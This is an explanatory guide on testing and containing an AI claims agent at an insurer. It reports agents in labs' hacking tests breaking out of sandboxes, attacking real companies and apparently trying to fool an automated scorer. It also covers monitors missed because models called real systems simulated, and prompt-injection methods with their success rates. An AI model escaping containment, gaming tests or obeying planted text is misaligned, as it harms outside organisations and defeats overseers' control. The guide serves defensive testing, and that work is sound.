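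A good score can still be useful. A model that wrongly suspects it is being tested at the insurer's office might behave well there too, and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may adapt their behaviour even when no evaluation is active. But the insurer would then depend on the model continuing to make that mistake.

### Updates after the test

The insurer may test one model and end up using another. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can change its safeguards, standing instructions or weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds), and customers may not notice.

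The original system card for Claude Fable 5 announced measures to make the model less effective at helping people build competing AI models. Unlike Anthropic's other safeguards, these "will not be visible to the user", according to a passage a commenter quoted in the Hacker News discussion *System Card*. Two days after the release, a changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described the earlier text as covering the "initial version" of these safeguards. The measures don't concern insurance claims, but they show that a developer can make a model less effective at some tasks without telling the user when it happens.

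The model that answers can also differ from one request to the next. When certain classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in 23% of runs on Gray Swan's injection benchmark, and in roughly half of the coding runs. The older model resisted injection about as well, with one successful attack in 1,653 runs compared with four in 5,471 for Fable 5.1. But this doesn't show that the two models read COBOL equally well.

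Announced updates also need new tests. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns developers that the model behaves differently from earlier ones in a few ways, and has sections on approvals and on instructions written for earlier models. The insurer's claims handlers approve every payment, so its staff should check that an updated agent still waits for their approval.

### Two formulas

An attacker can usually try more than once. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success therefore has the same form as the chance of at least one case of cheating over many tasks:

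1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If *p* is 1% and *k* is 100, this probability is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its product resists 99% of attacks, even though an attacker who sent 69 letters would have about a 50% chance of getting at least one through.

A related calculation shows how much a perfect test result proves. Suppose the insurer gives its agent *n* test letters and it handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest rate that still gives a clean result at least 5% of the time is the solution of (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

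*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. The test has not ruled out rates up to that level, but this does not mean that the true rate is probably that high.

| Test letters, no failures | Upper limit on failure rate | Failures in 10,000 letters at that rate | Chance of at least one failure in 100 letters at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000 | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 63% |
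| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 1% |

An insurer that receives 10,000 letters a month could test a model on 300 letters without a failure and still have a hundred failures a month. Checking a larger sample, such as 30,000 letters, is a lot of work for a person, which is one reason to limit the damage a failure can do as well as count failures.

Both formulas assume independence, which often doesn't hold. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that injection attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time with one attempt and 6.5% with up to 15. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 8.6%. It is probably lower because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, attacks might always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and never in the rest. The average success rate would be 1%, and a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen scenario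 would still have only a 1% chance of success, not the 63% that independence implies, but if the insurer's agent were the vulnerable scenario, the first malicious letter would succeed.

METR found something similar with ordinary tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third. Running one of those tasks six times gives hardly more information than running it once. Similarly, if the insurer's staff write 300 test letters by changing the names and dates in ten originals, they may have closer to ten trials than 300. With ten trials, the upper limit is about 26%, not the 30% given by the 3/*n* shortcut, which is too rough for so few trials.

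The formula gives too low an answer, however, when attackers learn from each attempt. A claimant may learn from the insurer's reply to one letter how to word the next, so *p* rises as the attack goes on. A more basic problem is that the 3/*n* rule applies only to letters like those in the test, so handling ten thousand honest letters without a mistake is almost no evidence that the model would handle a dishonest one correctly.

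### What the law makes developers disclose

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, with the audits starting in 2028.

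The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about the models' capabilities and limitations. Developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm must also test them, including by attacking them, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself since August 2026 and can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

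These laws give the insurer more to read, but they mostly cover much larger disasters than a damaged claims file. California's definition of a catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. An agent that paid 500 storm claims twice would fall far below that threshold. Incident reports also go to the authorities, so a customer may not see them. A published framework still leaves the developer a lot of discretion. Mowshowitz complains that each new Anthropic model scores higher on the company's biological tests, but that it remains unclear what score would trigger stricter rules.

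The model provider's duty to inform companies that build on its model is probably the most useful one for an insurer that uses its agent in the EU. Elsewhere, the insurer would have to ask for the same information in its contract, along with notice of any change to the model or its safeguards.

### Running downloadable weights

The insurer can avoid silent updates by running an open-weight model on its own computers. The model then stays the same until the insurer changes it, so staff can repeat last year's test on the same weights. The medical details in claim letters can also stay on those computers.

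However, the developer's hosted safeguards do not come with the weights. In many of its own products, Anthropic checks the results of tool calls for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Its coding tool has a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. OpenAI's Codex has a mode in which a second model reviews actions that need elevated permissions. An insurer that runs its own model has to build or buy equivalents and test them. An insurer that uses a hosted model should still check which of these protections it gets, since some belong to the developer's coding tool and won't automatically work in another company's harness.

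No outside company monitors a downloaded model for misuse either. If an intruder reached the insurer's server and used the model to search the network for flaws, no developer would notice or cut off access. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but anyone who can retrain the weights can weaken those refusals.

Published scores are also less useful when a company runs its own copy of an open model. Companies often compress the weights to run on cheaper hardware, or train the model further on their own documents. Either step can change how the model behaves, so the developer may have tested a slightly different model from the one in use. The insurer may also get less information, because the EU exempts developers of many open models from the duty to inform companies that build on them, unless the models pose the most serious risks. If researchers later find an easy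 way to steer the model, the developer cannot repair the insurer's copy. The insurer's staff have to learn of the problem, then download, test and install a new version, which adds to their backlog of patches.

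## Building a test environment that resembles production and contains the model

To test its claims agent, the insurer needs a system with the same screens, odd records and nightly batch run as the real one. But nobody yet knows what the agent will do, so it must not be able to reach a real claimant, the live claims file or the bank. These requirements conflict because the connections and data that make a copy realistic can also let the agent's mistakes affect real people and systems. For example, the insurer would learn most by sending a test payment file to the bank's real gateway, but that could trigger real payments.

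### Copying the old system

The closest copy of production is usually a second partition on the insurer's own mainframe. A mainframe can run several operating systems side by side, each in its own partition, and many owners keep one partition for testing. Programs behave there as they do in production because the hardware is the same. However, partitions often share disks, so a test job that names the live claims file may be able to open it. Only a permission setting then protects the file, and many old systems have weak permissions.

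An emulator offers more separation. It imitates the mainframe's processor on an ordinary server, so the old operating system and the COBOL programs can run unchanged. Staff can put the server on its own network, save its disks before a test and restore them afterwards. The main drawback is that timing can differ from production. If the real batch run locks the claims file for three hours, but the emulated run locks it for only two minutes because it has less data, the agent may never encounter the lock. The insurer would then not learn whether the agent waits for the file or stops another program to get it.

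Another option is to recompile the COBOL programs for Linux, but small differences between the two systems can then cause false test results. IBM mainframes sort letters before digits, while most other computers sort digits first. A program that merges two sorted lists of claims might therefore skip records on Linux that it would find on the mainframe, and staff might blame the agent.

The insurer can't copy the bank's gateway or an outside service that checks vehicle registrations. Staff can instead record real requests and responses for a few weeks, then have a small program play back the matching response. This works well for lookups but badly for actions that should change later responses. An agent that proposes a payment and then looks up the claim would get the old record, treat the proposal as failed, and perhaps submit it again, making a double payment that the recording caused. A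 playback program that keeps track of changes avoids this, but somebody has to rewrite part of the old system's rules and will probably get some wrong.

### Masked data, synthetic data and decoys

Masking replaces names, policy numbers and bank details with invented ones in the same format. The replacements have to be consistent across files, or the programs can no longer match a claim to its policy. Masked records keep the oddities of forty years of data entry, such as a date of 00/00/00 that an old program treats as "unknown". They also keep some of the privacy risk, because a rare illness, a date and an amount may together identify a claimant without a name, and masking programs miss names buried in letters. If an outside provider hosts the model, that text also leaves the insurer's network.

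Synthetic data exposes no real claimants because a program invents every record. But it contains only what its designer thought of, and few designers would think of the zero date. Synthetic letters can also reveal to the agent that it is in a test. Anthropic notes that messages supposedly from people may reveal a simulation if they sound like a language model wrote them. It isn't clear how this would bias the results. Fable 5.2 cheated less when a prompt mentioned a benchmark, but in Anthropic's replays of one incident, newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. The insurer might therefore use masked records on the mainframe and have staff write the letters by changing the facts in real ones.

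The contact details in those letters should belong to nobody. Internet standards reserve domain names such as example.com for this purpose, and the British regulator Ofcom reserves telephone numbers for use in drama.

A decoy credential is a password or key that opens nothing real and raises an alarm when anyone tries it. The insurer could leave one in an old script, in place of the shared service account's real password. No claims task requires it, so false alarms should be rare. However, a decoy shows only that the agent would try a stray password, and not how much further it might have gone with a real one. Staff can test this by making the decoy open a fake system, but they would have to build that system too.

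### How OpenAI's models left a test in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that it never intended to release. It was testing the models' capabilities to learn what safeguards a product would need. OpenAI switched off its classifiers and left out its production system prompt and the second model that reviews risky actions. Joshua Saxe, who formerly worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, calls this kind of testing "totally normal" in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*.

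Without those safeguards, OpenAI relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop whatever runs inside it from affecting anything outside. The agents had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the only connection it allowed them was to Artifactory, a service that fetches and stores software packages. Artifactory was meant to be a safe intermediary, but it could reach the internet and had flaws nobody had discovered, and many agents logged in to it with the same credential.

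There had been warnings for two months. According to OpenAI, on 8 May an agent tried to make Artifactory fetch files that the agent needed but could not reach. Within days, agents were leaving requests for one another in Artifactory, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this around then. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines, but the on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run.

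Artifactory was not a target in the exercise, but the alarm may have looked like a sign that the test was working, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to probe computers. A week later the agents overloaded Artifactory, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator rights. It rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared credential from new work and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again the next day, and they soon exploited another unknown flaw in Artifactory.

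METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they used logins exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to enter parts of its production network. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials and some internal data.

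OpenAI thinks the agents were looking for the answers to the test, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. In either case, tasks that may have had no solution played a large part. Of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, 93% came from the 22% of ExploitGym that no model has solved, which made an unsolved task about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

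Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion and its staff rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. They did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion, and concerned a separate attack on its own infrastructure. OpenAI linked the two attacks on 20 July, when staff found Hugging Face's credentials among files the agents had stored.

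Hugging Face also had trouble investigating the attack because hosted frontier models blocked its requests for analysis. Their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. The insurer should find out before an emergency which model it can use to analyse its logs.

OpenAI then shut down ExploitGym and the research model, and removed Artifactory from that research environment. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines, with one set of network restrictions at the sandbox and an independent set around the wider cluster. It is also adding decoys and has expanded a monitor that reads agents' reasoning and actions. The most serious alarms page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

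OpenAI says this monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it already knowing what the attack looked like. The 30-minute rule may matter more, because in June the alarm worked but the run continued.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth, from January 2026. Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had misunderstood each other, so machines that should have been offline, and were offline according to Claude's prompt, had internet access. The models therefore didn't have to break out of a sandbox.

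In one test, the invented target company shared its name with a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the invented company, it attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public package registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic initially managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

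Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but its later assessment was harsher. Researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model behaved much as before until the evidence became unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by chance, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

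The insurer can again act more easily on the operational explanation, since Anthropic believes none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline. The later findings are a reason not to rely on the prompt in place of an offline environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recommends that testers write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because falsely telling a model that there is no internet may lead it to treat real systems as pretend ones.

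Anthropic's results also show a weakness in monitors that read a model's reasoning. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model kept writing that its environment was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack if that model had not written about the harm it noticed. Checking each run twice, with and without the reasoning, would be safer. If a hosted model's full reasoning isn't available, the insurer will have to rely mainly on the actions.

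The AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident in July, during a test that deliberately gave agents internet access. AISI found that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute ended the tests, quarantined the environments and disabled access to the models later that day.

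### The EU's response

The European Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo). In August it sent questions to more than 30 AI companies, which *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes as its first regulatory step under the AI Act. In October it sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins. Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

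The EU is also looking into an earlier episode. Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* reports that OpenAI's agents left about 18,000 messages on DSEwiki, a German site for programmers, where they swapped answers to test questions. PYMNTS reports that the Commission has confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers such incidents, because it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said a break-out could still count as a failure to assess risks, but legal experts questioned that in October. The answer will matter most to developers. If the insurer's test agent damaged another company's system, the insurer would probably face questions under ordinary data protection and computer misuse laws, and calling it a test might not help much.

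### Rules for an ordinary company

The insurer's test environment should contain no credential that works in production, including ones the agent isn't supposed to use. The agents at OpenAI and PocketOS used credentials that nobody had given them for the task. Copying a mainframe partition also copies the passwords in its old scripts, so staff need to find and replace them, then confirm that the test logins fail on the live system.

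The firewall should block all outbound traffic by default. An agent that uses a hosted model needs an exception for the model developer's interface, and Anthropic advises keeping the key to that interface outside the sandbox. A small relay outside the sandbox can hold the key and add it to each request. This puts the relay in the position Artifactory was in, so it should forward requests only to the developer's interface. Before every run, staff should try to reach the internet, the live mainframe and the bank from inside the environment, and confirm that every attempt fails.

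Files can leave the test environment without the agent making any outside connection. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that Claude never reached the 15 systems in the package incident, because they fetched the package themselves. Old systems often have scheduled jobs that collect any file left in a certain folder, and one of those jobs could send a test payment file to the bank.

Each agent should have its own account rather than use the shared service account. Copies of the agent that will work separately in production should also have separate storage in the test, because shared storage gave OpenAI's agents a place to leave messages.

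Several layers of protection help only if they fail independently. Suppose the sandbox, the firewall and the mainframe's permissions each have a 5% chance of failing during a test. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in about one test in 8,000. But if one administrator password controls all three, anyone who steals it can defeat them all. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. The insurer should therefore keep its logs on a separate machine, where the test environment can add entries but not change existing ones.

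A person should try every test task with the agent's tools and permissions before the agent attempts it, to find tasks that are impossible by accident. Real claims files do get locked, so deliberately blocked tasks are worth including as long as the instructions allow the agent to stop and report the problem.

A named person who can be reached by telephone must have the authority to stop the test, and should have practised doing it. It helps to agree in advance that certain events, such as the use of a decoy or an attempt to reach the internet, stop the test before anyone investigates. A claims agent has hardly any legitimate reason to scan a network, so the decision to stop should be easier than the one OpenAI's responders faced in June. If the test includes the overnight batch run, either the person with authority to stop it stays up or a program stops it automatically.

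After a serious incident, staff should save the logs, destroy the environment, rebuild it from an image made before the test, and replace every password the old environment held. Cleaning up selectively is risky because staff may miss something that later agents can use. On 19 July, agents running another OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to regain administrator rights.

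The rebuild should clear any notes the agent has saved, but it cannot remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI had trained its research model while agents were using the first message board, and that model's agents created a new board two days after the service was rebuilt.

### What a low-capability test can leave out

Suppose the insurer only wants to know whether a small model can extract the date and amount from a synthetic letter, and gives the model no tools. The model can then only produce text, so the test doesn't need a second sandbox, a rehearsed escape attempt or staff on call overnight. If the task is accidentally impossible, the model will probably just give a wrong answer. If the files contain no personal data or secrets, the insurer may only need to delete the output afterward instead of rebuilding the environment.

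Anthropic says its rules for outside testers don't apply to customers who use models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems far less often when they ran in the company's production harness. An insurer using such a product for ordinary claims work can therefore put less effort into stopping new kinds of attack on the sandbox. If the insurer gets special access to a model with weaker safeguards to attack its own mainframe, it needs to follow all the rules for outside testers.

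A less capable model may still try to get past its limits. In Anthropic's simulated coding tasks, which did not involve hacking, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of runs, compared with 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1. A less capable model might be worse at escaping, but three of Anthropic's real incidents required only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The insurer should therefore keep production credentials and shared accounts out of any test that gives a model tools, even a simple one, and leave outbound traffic blocked.

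## Designing the tests to run before deployment

Once the insurer has a contained copy of its claims system, it can start testing the agent. Staff should find out what the agent can reach before they try to attack it. Otherwise they may spend days testing for harms the agent cannot cause and never test a connection that everyone has forgotten.

### From access to scenarios

Logging in to the copy with the agent's own credentials is a better way to find out what the agent can reach than reading a design document, which describes the access somebody intended. Staff can try to open a claim outside the agent's queue, alter a policy, start a batch job and write to a shared folder. At the insurer, this would soon show that an agent meant to propose payments can also make them. Staff should also check what each successful action could trigger, since a scheduled job may send a file in the wrong folder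 to the bank overnight.

For each item on the list, staff then name the worst plausible harm and who could cause it. A red team tests a system by attacking it as a real adversary would. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes how Microsoft's red team also plays ordinary users who run into failures by accident. At the insurer, the possible sources of harm would include a claimant who wants more than the claim is worth, a former contractor who knows the screens, a claims handler who types the wrong claim number, and the agent itself, which could cause harm unprovoked.

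The testers also need to know what each attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage in the system's life when they happen. A tester playing the claimant can write letters and read the replies but should not see the agent's list of tools, while a tester playing the contractor should see that list.

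A scenario combines one person, one route and one harm, described precisely enough for two people to agree on whether it happened. For example, staff can check whether the mainframe holds a proposal for more than the garage's invoice, whereas "the agent behaves badly" is too vague to score. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends including unusual cases and varying the tools, the access and the timing. In one of its examples, an agent gets permission at start-up and keeps relying on that answer after circumstances change. Many teams would miss this scenario, which staff can test by withdrawing the agent's access to a claim halfway through a task and checking whether its next request fails.

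### What NIST, OWASP and MITRE ATLAS add

No published document provides a ready-made plan for testing an agent on a mainframe. Even the best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international evaluation network, does not cover red teaming or agent tests. It refers readers to NIST and METR for agent tests.

NIST mainly contributes a method and a vocabulary. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a draft four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own objectives, which suits an insurer whose system is unlike any other. NIST's draft taxonomy has a new index of attacks on agents, and NIST (2026) is taking comments on the draft until 18 December. NIST is also developing sets of security controls for single agents and groups of agents. These are now listed under *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a September executive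 order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, publishes lists of common risks that can help a team find gaps in its own list. Its 2025 list for language models includes prompt injection, excessive agency and "unbounded consumption", according to a summary by the security vendor Akto. The last of these might prompt a team focused on fraud to ask whether the agent could use up the mainframe's capacity during the batch run. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025) introduces a separate list for agents, released in December 2025. Its risks include hijacked goals, misused tools and abused identities.

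MITRE ATLAS catalogues techniques for attacking AI models, such as prompt injection and denial of service. The older MITRE ATT&CK covers ordinary intrusions, such as stealing passwords and data. Microsoft's red team draws on both, and the insurer should too, because one attack could start with prompt injection through a planted paragraph and end with a stolen password.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list focus on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. OWASP's agent list presumably fills part of this gap, but no general list will cover the insurer's year-end run. Staff should therefore write their own scenarios first and then check the published lists for anything they missed, because if they start from the lists, they will probably test only what is on them.

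### Setting thresholds before anyone sees a result

The insurer should decide what failure rate it will tolerate before the tests run, by estimating what each failure would cost. If it waits until planted text has worked in three scenarios out of sixty, someone who wants to launch will argue that 5% is tolerable.

Suppose 20 claimants a month plant text in their letters, the text works in 5% of cases, claims handlers miss a quarter of the resulting proposals, and each missed proposal costs £1,500. The expected loss is 20 × 0.05 × 0.25 × £1,500, or £375 a month, which the insurer might well accept. The number of dishonest claimants is a guess, but staff can measure the share of proposals that handlers miss by mixing letters with planted text into a day's work without telling the handlers which they are.

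Each harm needs its own threshold, because a buyer can learn almost nothing about the danger from a success rate averaged over very different harms. In January 2025, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported an average success rate of 57% across five attack goals tested on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The goals ranged from sending a harmless email to deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom.

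Some harms are unacceptable at any rate. If a letter about one claim changes another customer's claim even once in testing, the insurer should stop the launch. Testing a sample cannot prove that the rate is zero, so the insurer also needs a technical barrier against this harm and should test that barrier. For other harms, the insurer should compare the upper bound on the failure rate with the threshold.

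### What makes red teaming strong

A red team should attack the whole system that will go live, including the scanner that reads the post, because the format of the input can affect whether an attack works. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) found that models are less likely to obey planted instructions when they receive the text as an image. Human attackers succeeded on 97.6% of tasks against Claude Haiku 4.5 with plain text, but on 7.1% with images of text. If the insurer tests with letters as plain text and then gives the live agent scanned pages, or the reverse, its test results could be badly wrong.

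Tests should also let attackers adapt their attacks, within a stated budget. In CAISI's experiment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new attack written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed their attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, so the result did not come only from fitting the attack to the test. The budget has to appear next to the result because success rises quickly over successive iterations, and a supplier could honestly report the rate from any of them. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that, in tests on customer-record software, an automated attacker's success rate rose from about 37% on the first iteration to over 85% within three and nearly 100% after ten.

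Repeating the same attack matters too, because a model can respond differently each time. When CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, average success rose from 57% to 80%. That is still well below 100%, so some goals must have been much harder to achieve than others, and the insurer should find out which ones and why.

The testing team needs somebody who knows the old system. For example, an outside expert in prompt injection can make the agent submit an unusual claim code, but may not know that the code skips a check because of a merger in 1994. A retired programmer who worked on the system might remember this quickly.

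The testers should not report to the team that wants to launch, because that team has an incentive to dismiss failures as flukes. They could report to internal audit, or to the executive whose budget would bear the losses. If they are outside contractors, their fee and next contract should not depend on the system passing.

Even a strong red team mostly finds flaws and does not measure how common they are. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when attack success rates count as measurements, and quotes Anthropic's description of red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can precede quantitative tests. The insurer could let its testers explore freely for a week and add what they find to the scenarios before measuring success rates. It should also record which techniques worked, because a team that reuses one trick may report a high success rate and still leave most weaknesses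 unexamined. In one test, successful attacks by *AutoPI* (2026), an automated attacker, covered 31 of 34 known techniques, while none of three rival attackers covered more than 22.

### Human and automated attackers

OpenAI compared its automated attacker, GPT-Red, with human contestants on the same scenarios against GPT-5.1. It reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and humans in 13%. Much of GPT-Red's advantage came from being able to send trial attacks to the model and see how it responded. An ordinary GPT-5.5 without that access did about as well as the humans.

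The human figure may also understate what experts can do. Nasr and colleagues point out that open contests attract many inexperienced people, who lower the average. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2025 contest in which about 3% of 1.8 million attacks succeeded. OpenAI itself notes that humans may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

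Zhang and colleagues instead hired seven experts, who spent 144 hours attacking four models in a simulated bank, at a cost of about $20,000. The experts could see the agent's responses and tool calls. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attack worked when the model received plain text.

| Model | Seven fixed templates | Human experts | Human and automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|---|
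| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 47.6% | 83.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

The fixed templates ran on a broader set of 130 tasks, so that column is not strictly comparable with the others. But a buyer who relied on it would have thought Haiku 4.5 was nearly immune. Automated attacks added a great deal to what the experts found for GPT-5.4 mini, but nothing for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The lack of gain on those two models is weak evidence against automation, because the automated attackers had practised only on other models.

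The insurer should therefore use both, and let the automated attacker practise on the insurer's own agent. People can concentrate on understanding the old system and inventing new kinds of attack, while the program tries hundreds of variations. Automation can also help test the network around the agent. Gray Swan's *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals* reports that an AI system came second overall in a trial on a live company network, beating 90% of the human professionals.

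### The insurer's four tests

The insurer's plan has four main tests, one for each harm it worries about most. All the figures are invented, and the upper bounds are at 95% confidence. When a test has no failures in *n* trials, the 3/*n* rule gives a rough upper bound on the failure rate. With one failure the 3 becomes about 4.7, and with two, about 6.3. The table uses exact values.

| Test | Threshold | Trials | Failures | Upper bound | Decision |
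|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text | bound under 5% | 60 scenarios, up to 20 letters each | 3 | 12.4% | Repair |
| Planted text, after repair | same | 60 new scenarios | 0 | 4.9% | Pass |
| Wrong payment | bound under 0.5% | 1,500 past letters | 2 | 0.42% | Pass |
| Batch overload | no late batch | 12 nights | 2 | 44% | Add a query limit |
| Query limit | bound under 1% | 300 heavy queries | 0 | just under 1% | Pass |
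| Rollback | no failed restore | 10 rehearsals | 1 | 39% | Repair |
| Rollback, after repair | same | 10 rehearsals | 0 | 26% | Allow proposals only |

**Planted text.** Two human testers, an automated attacker and a retired claims programmer try to get the agent to propose an unjustified payment. Each scenario counts as one trial, in which the attackers may send up to 20 letters and learn from the replies. They succeed in three scenarios by including a paragraph formatted like the insurer's routing slip, with a note that an engineer has inspected the damage. GPT-Red used a similar trick on a real vending-machine agent, which accepted fabricated details that made a message seem to come from a trusted administrator.

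The insurer changes the interface to reject any large proposal without an inspection record on the mainframe. It doesn't just tell the agent to distrust routing slips, because an attacker would soon find another disguise. After the change, the attackers fail in all 60 new scenarios. At least 59 trials without a successful attack are needed to put the upper bound on the attack success rate below 5% at 95% confidence, so one successful attack would have meant another repair or a larger test.

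The test for **wrong payments** measures the mistakes the agent makes when nobody is attacking it. The agent processes 1,500 past letters, and staff compare its proposals with what the insurer paid. The two differ in 31 cases. Experienced handlers review these and find that the original clerk was wrong in eight, the agent was wrong in two, and either answer was reasonable in the other 21. The threshold comes from an earlier audit, which found that clerks made mistakes in 0.5% of payments. This method takes little work because the answers already exist, but it misses any case where the agent and the clerk made the same mistake.

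One of the agent's errors is a missing zero in a bank account number. Zhang and colleagues found that models reading images of text sometimes miscount repeated digits. GPT-5.5 copied 97.3% of words containing digits, web addresses or email addresses without error, and Haiku 4.5 copied 92.7%. The agent passes, but the insurer decides to take bank details only from the policy record and to test new or changed details separately.

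**Batch overload.** Just before the batch run starts, a handler asks the agent for every water-damage claim since 1990. The agent's query reads the whole claims file and slows the programs that need it. On two of twelve test nights, the batch misses the bank's deadline.

Repeating this test is impractical, because twelve clean nights would still leave an upper bound of 22%, and showing a rate below 1% would take about 300 nights. The insurer instead sets the mainframe to cancel any query from the agent that runs longer than 30 seconds, and to refuse all the agent's queries during the batch. Staff can test the time limit 300 times in an afternoon with the heaviest queries they can write. They then run five more nights with as much permitted traffic as possible. Five nights are too few to show a low rate, but they would expose a crude mistake, such as a limit that applies to the wrong account.

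**Failed rollback.** Staff let the agent corrupt a set of claims on the copy, then try to restore them before the payment file is due. In one of ten rehearsals, they restore the claims file but not its index, so the programs cannot find half the claims. After they correct the rollback instructions, ten more rehearsals succeed.

The bound is still 26%. Getting it below 5% would take 59 clean rehearsals, or about six weeks at half a day each. The insurer decides that the agent may propose payments, which a handler can reject without restoring anything, but may not change claim records.

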